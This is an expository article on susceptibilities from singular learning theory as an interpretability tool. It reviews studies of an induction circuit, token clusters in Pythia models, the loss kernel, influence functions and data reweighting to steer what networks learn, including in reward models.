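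Their calculation has another complication, because it uses two sets of samples. Only the head's weights vary in the first set, and all the network's weights vary in the second, which supplies the average of ΔL. One can rearrange their formula as

$$\chi = -\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{head}}[\phi, \Delta L] + \langle \phi \rangle_{\text{head}} \left(\langle \Delta L \rangle_{\text{all}} - \langle \Delta L \rangle_{\text{head}}\right).$$

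The first term is the covariance in the example. The second is large for tokens whose loss rises more than average when the whole network is disturbed. It contains an average over all weights that is the same for every head and could easily outweigh the covariance. If the loss is quadratic and the data constrain 1,000 directions in the head's weights, φ typically varies by only about 4.5% around its mean, which keeps the covariance small.

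### The induction circuit in a small transformer

Baker and colleagues studied a language model with three million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads, and no MLP blocks. Earlier research had found its induction circuit, which continues patterns that appeared earlier in the text. If "the cat" has occurred once, the circuit makes "cat" more likely after the next "the". Three heads in the first layer record each token and the one before it. Two induction heads in the second layer use this information to find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed.

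They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, including legal opinions, emails and code. For each layer, they made a table of susceptibilities with one row per token and one column per head, then applied principal component analysis. This finds the combination of columns that accounts for the most variation, then the combination that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

| Component | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Pattern in the data |
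|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, repeats and closing brackets against word starts and spaces |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against repeats |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Partly closing brackets |

The first component was nearly uniform across heads. Baker and colleagues connect it with word segmentation, one of the first problems a language model has to solve. The shared term in their formula could be another explanation. Word endings, repeats and closing brackets are often easy to predict from context, so disturbing the whole network should raise the loss on them more than on most tokens. That would give them positive values for every head, as in the first component.

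The induction circuit appeared in the second component. The circuit's five heads all had positive loadings, and the other eleven heads had negative ones. Repeated sequences were at the negative end of the data, so the circuit heads expressed repeats more than the other heads did. Baker and colleagues found the same division in all four networks they trained from different random starts.

The 0.39% share is small, but it measures how much the heads' responses vary along this pattern, not how important the circuit is. The second component accounts for about 39% of the variation that remains in layer 0, and 45% in layer 1, after removing the response shared by all heads. The match with the circuit is unlikely to be a coincidence. Eight heads can be split into two groups in 127 ways, so a random split would isolate the right heads in one layer less than 1% of the time.

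Baker and colleagues used the same few hundred posterior draws for every token, so a sampling error could affect all rows of the table together and create a small component of its own. The number of tokens is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. The pattern's repetition in four networks is much better evidence that it is real.

Still, the researchers knew which heads to look for. The third component was harder to interpret because it had no clear match. Earlier work had linked three of its five positively loaded heads to closing brackets, but the role of another was unclear. In a network without a known circuit, an analyst would have to decide which of many tiny components are worth explaining.

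Susceptibilities can also separate different uses of the same token. For one head in the first layer, the token "to" had mostly positive susceptibilities as an ordinary English word and negative ones as part of a LaTeX command for an arrow.

Baker and colleagues also removed two of the heads, one at a time, and found that the resulting change in loss on each token had almost no correlation with the susceptibilities. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information, which is possible, since removing a head is a much larger change than varying its weights slightly. But a statistic that doesn't track what the head does for each token would also produce a near-zero correlation. The match with the induction circuit makes this explanation less likely for the second component, although most of the variation in the raw values comes from the first.

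Another standard approach measures how a component directly changes the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. Researchers have used it to identify neurons that promote or suppress particular words. In a preliminary investigation, Baker and colleagues found no simple relation between these direct effects and susceptibilities. The two can differ because a component can also influence a token indirectly, through later layers. A head that "suppresses" a token in the sense of susceptibilities may therefore not directly lower its score.

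### Clusters in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They calculated the susceptibilities of 32 components for 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 datasets. This gave each token a list of 32 numbers. They then looked for groups of tokens with similar lists.

The researchers first subtracted each token's average across components, which removes the response that all components share. They then connected each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for groups with many connections inside the group and few to tokens outside it. Their algorithm found 510 clusters. A language model wrote descriptions of the clusters, and the researchers checked these descriptions by hand. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of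 the examples.

Many clusters grouped tokens by use rather than identity. An asterisk for multiplication was in a different cluster from one that marked italics, and opening quotation marks were separate from closing ones. Conversely, the letters h, u, y, o and w shared a cluster when they were variables after a multiplication sign.

Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters with a theory of modes, which are patterns that link kinds of context to kinds of continuation. For example, suppose three equally common contexts end in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first, a new line always follows the second, and each follows the third half the time. Singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into independent patterns, gives two modes: the average of the two continuations and the contrast between them. The third context has no weight in the contrast, because both continuations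 are equally likely after it.

For a token y in context x, the list of susceptibilities is a sum over pairs of modes:

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{a,b} s_{ab}(x, y)\,\chi_{ab} - \bar{\chi}.$$

Here s measures how much a pair of modes accounts for y following x, χ_ab is the network's response to that pair, and the last term is a constant. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar values of s, and therefore similar susceptibilities. Nobody can calculate the modes of real text, because its exact distribution is unknown. The theory therefore explains why clusters might form but doesn't predict which ones will.

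The values of s depend only on the data, so a cluster is evidence that the text contains a pattern and that the network is sensitive to it. Networks with different mechanisms could be sensitive to the same pattern, so a cluster doesn't show which mechanism a network uses.

Gordon and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see whether another method finds similar structure. These are auxiliary networks that learn to describe a model's internal activity with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature counted as a match for a cluster if it was unusually active on at least 80% of the cluster's sampled tokens. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match, and most of the matching features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other clusters.

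The autoencoders came from a different model, Pythia-70M, which probably lowered the match rate. But matches were also easier to find because the test searched three layers with 32,768 features each, and because many clusters consist of a single token, such as the word "will". A feature that detects that word would match the cluster regardless of how the network uses the word. Showing that the agreement concerns function would require a comparison with the match rate for tokens grouped by identity alone.

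In larger Pythia models, tokens from the original clusters remained closer together than random groups did. But the algorithm found fewer clusters when applied to those models directly, with 358 at 31 million parameters and 249 at 1.4 billion. Larger models presumably respond to more patterns, so the lower count probably reflects a limit of the method. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder with more weights, distances between longer lists are noisier, and more patterns may blur the clusters together.

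### Replacing the posterior with noise

All these results depend on varying the weights, but random noise also varies them. Gordon and colleagues therefore tested whether the posterior matters by repeating the analysis with nβ set to zero. This removes the loss from the sampling distribution and leaves only the Gaussian term centred on the trained weights, so each sample is the trained weights plus noise with equal variance in every direction.

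| | Posterior samples | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average tokens per cluster | 976 | 567 |
| Variation in the first principal component | 71% | 87% |
| Average variety of tokens in a cluster (entropy) | 1.23 | 0.94 |

Noise alone produced more than half as many clusters as the posterior did, so some of the structure must come from how the network's losses respond to any disturbance, and finding it doesn't require a posterior. But the posterior added a good deal. Its clusters covered about 64% of tokens, compared with 21% for noise. The noise clusters also failed to separate opening from closing quotation marks, and the components' responses were more alike with noise.

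A quadratic approximation shows where the two methods differ. Consider a single weight, and let μ be the curvature of the average loss and κ the curvature of one token's loss. If the weight has a Gaussian distribution with variance v around its trained value, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}[\phi, \ell] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu\,\kappa\,v^2, \qquad v_{\text{posterior}} = \frac{1}{n\beta\mu + \gamma}, \qquad v_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{\gamma},$$

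where ℓ is the token's loss and γ is the strength of the pull. For Pythia-14M, Gordon and colleagues used nβ = 3 and γ = 300. With these values, the data halve the variance of a direction with a curvature of 100 but reduce it by only about 1% for a curvature of 1. The posterior thus differs from noise mainly in steep directions, where it prevents a few sensitive combinations of weights from dominating the covariance.

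Curvature alone could explain the better clusters, without the complicated geometry that motivates singular learning theory. A stricter control would use Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the posterior samples. If that noise produced the same clusters, curvature would be enough to explain them. This is plausible because Ji and colleagues found that curvature accounted for almost all of the loss changes close to the trained weights of Pythia-1B.

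The comparison also shows how much the results depend on the analyst's settings. Noise is the posterior at one extreme value of nβ. Baker and colleagues used nβ = 30, ten times the value for Pythia-14M, and Gordon and colleagues used 10 for their two largest models. Baker and colleagues say the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities remains poorly understood, and they consider sampling quality the main limitation of their method. Their concern is reasonable because standard chains can drift far from the trained network. A cluster or component that appears over a wide range of settings is more credible than one that depends on a particular value.

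### Influence functions and the loss kernel

The covariance formula works for any observable. If φ is the loss on a test example and the change in the data adds weight to one training example, the response is

$$-\operatorname{Cov}[\ell_{\text{test}}, \ell_{\text{train}}].$$

Statisticians call this a Bayesian influence function. It estimates how extra weight on the training example would change the loss on the test example. In the table of four samples, the losses on A and C have a covariance of −0.0375, so training more on C would raise the loss on A. We would expect this if the head promotes one and suppresses the other.

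The formula generalises an older tool. If the loss has a single well-defined minimum with curvature matrix H, the posterior nearby is roughly Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹/(nβ). To first order, each loss changes in proportion to its gradient g, so

$$-\operatorname{Cov}[\ell_{\text{test}}, \ell_{\text{train}}] \approx -\frac{1}{n\beta}\, g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}.$$

Apart from the factor 1/(nβ), this is the classical influence function, which researchers have long used to find which training examples affect a prediction. The classical version requires the inverse of H, which does not exist if the loss is flat in some direction, as it is along the hyperbola of exact fits in the two-weight network. Because the covariance requires no inverse, Philipp Kreer and colleagues proposed a local Bayesian version for neural networks in 2025.

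In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) use the same covariance without the minus sign, for every pair of inputs instead of one training and one test example. A large positive value means that the same weight changes tend to damage the network's performance on both inputs, which suggests that the network handles them similarly.

This measure can in principle distinguish mechanisms that compute the same function. Suppose two networks both return 1 for each of two inputs, but the first uses a single weight for both inputs and the second uses a separate weight for each, as a lookup table would. Varying the first network's weight changes both losses by the same amount, so the losses have a correlation of 1. Varying the second network's two weights independently gives a correlation of 0. A measure based only on the trained networks' outputs could not show this difference, because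 the outputs are identical.

Adam and colleagues tested the idea on a small transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97. Across 10,000 inputs, covariances were large within each task and close to zero between tasks. The theory predicts this if the tasks use separate mechanisms. However, the tasks had different input symbols, which already gave them some separate weights. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the rest of the network also separated the tasks.

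For Inception-v1, an image classifier, the kernel's groups of photographs resembled a standard hierarchy of word meanings. Dogs were near other mammals, and animals were far from vehicles. An untrained version of the network showed no such organisation. This is good evidence that the kernel reflects something the network learned, but it doesn't reveal the steps the network uses to recognise a dog.

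Adam and colleagues stress that the kernel shows correlation, not causation, and that it depends on the strength of the pull towards the trained weights. Even a correlation of zero doesn't prove that two mechanisms are separate. If a weight w varies symmetrically around zero, the losses 1 + w and 1 + w² have zero covariance, although both depend on w. Adam and colleagues therefore recommend using the kernel to generate hypotheses for more direct experiments.

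### Retraining networks on altered data

A susceptibility is a prediction about what would happen if the data changed, so researchers can test it by changing the data. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) start by choosing a change in the network's structure, then calculate which change in the data should produce it and train new networks on the altered data.

Let μ be a list of posterior averages, such as one for each attention head, and let h be a list of extra weights on the training examples. If the matrix χ contains all the susceptibilities, then for small changes, leaving out the factor nβ,

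$$d\mu = \chi\, dh, \qquad dh = \chi^{+}\, d\mu_{\text{target}}.$$

The pseudoinverse χ⁺ gives the smallest change in the data that produces the target, if any change can. Suppose three training examples have susceptibilities of (3, 0, 1) for one solution and (0, 3, 1) for another. To lower the first solution's average by 1 and raise the second's by 1, the pseudoinverse gives weight changes of −1/3, +1/3 and 0 for the three examples. The third example's weight stays the same because it affects both solutions equally.

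#### Promoting and suppressing a circuit

The first experiment used the same small transformer as Baker and colleagues. The second principal component links the induction circuit to repeated sequences, so under the formula, the tokens to reweight are those at that end of the component. Wang and Murfet multiplied these tokens' contribution to the training loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four networks for each value.

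With a factor of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Factors of 2 and 4 made them form earlier, and networks with a factor of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. Wang and Murfet checked this with a standard score based on where a head attends, so the check doesn't depend on susceptibilities.

The experiment shows that the second component identifies data that the circuit needs. But the circuit predicts repeated sequences, so anyone who knew that would expect the circuit to disappear without them. The calculation would be more impressive if it worked better than selecting repeated sequences directly, or if it could be used to control a circuit whose purpose nobody knew beforehand.

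#### Choosing between two algorithms

In the second experiment, a harder test, small transformers learned to decide whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. Following earlier work, Wang and Murfet left out of the training data all wrongly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, such as ")(". Two rules then fit every training example, one that checks the nesting and one that only compares the two counts. The omitted strings show which rule a network has learned, because the nesting rule rejects them and the counting rule accepts them.

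Among solutions with equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training examples that would raise one rule's coefficient more than the other's, and found two recognisable types. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, and adding more of them should make the posterior favour the nesting rule less. "Almost equal" strings have nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but often close parentheses that were never opened, and adding more of them should make the posterior favour the counting rule less. Wang and Murfet generated more strings of each type, added them to the training data, and trained 100 networks on each version.

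| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

Both changes went in the predicted direction, and the first eliminated the nesting rule. The two rules give the same answers on all the added strings, so those strings didn't show the networks which rule was right. This is the strongest evidence so far that susceptibilities carry information about what a network will learn.

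The posterior-based explanation held up less well than the prediction about behaviour. After the first change, estimates of the learning coefficient rose for the nesting rule and hardly moved for the counting rule, as intended. The second change should have raised the coefficient of the counting rule, but the estimates fell for both rules, most of all for nesting. This also favours nesting, so the predicted outcome occurred, though not through the predicted cause. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a formula that holds only for very small changes.

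The argument also assumes that gradient descent tends to find the solutions that the posterior favours. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis and count their results as further support for it. But added examples can also affect training in ways unrelated to posterior volume, for example by changing which rule reduces the loss fastest in the first few steps. Also, the two rules are different functions that agree on the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that susceptibilities can distinguish mechanisms with identical outputs on every input.

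#### Reward models

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) extends the approach to reward models, which score a language model's answers according to human preferences. Developers use these scores to train the language model, so a bias in the reward model can spread to the language model's behaviour. The study's reward model learned from pairs of answers in Skywork, a public preference dataset.

The paper treats bias as a property of how the model computes its scores. It expresses that computation as a set of posterior averages, calculates their susceptibility to each training pair, and uses these susceptibilities to reweight the pairs. The test is whether a model retrained on the reweighted pairs is less biased.

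Unlike the parentheses task, this one has no short list of known algorithms, and a model may have several biases at once. If a reward model prefers long answers, for example, a simple correction would be to give less weight to pairs in which the longer answer won. A reduction in bias would support the posterior calculation only if it were larger than such corrections achieve and if tests that don't use susceptibilities confirmed it.
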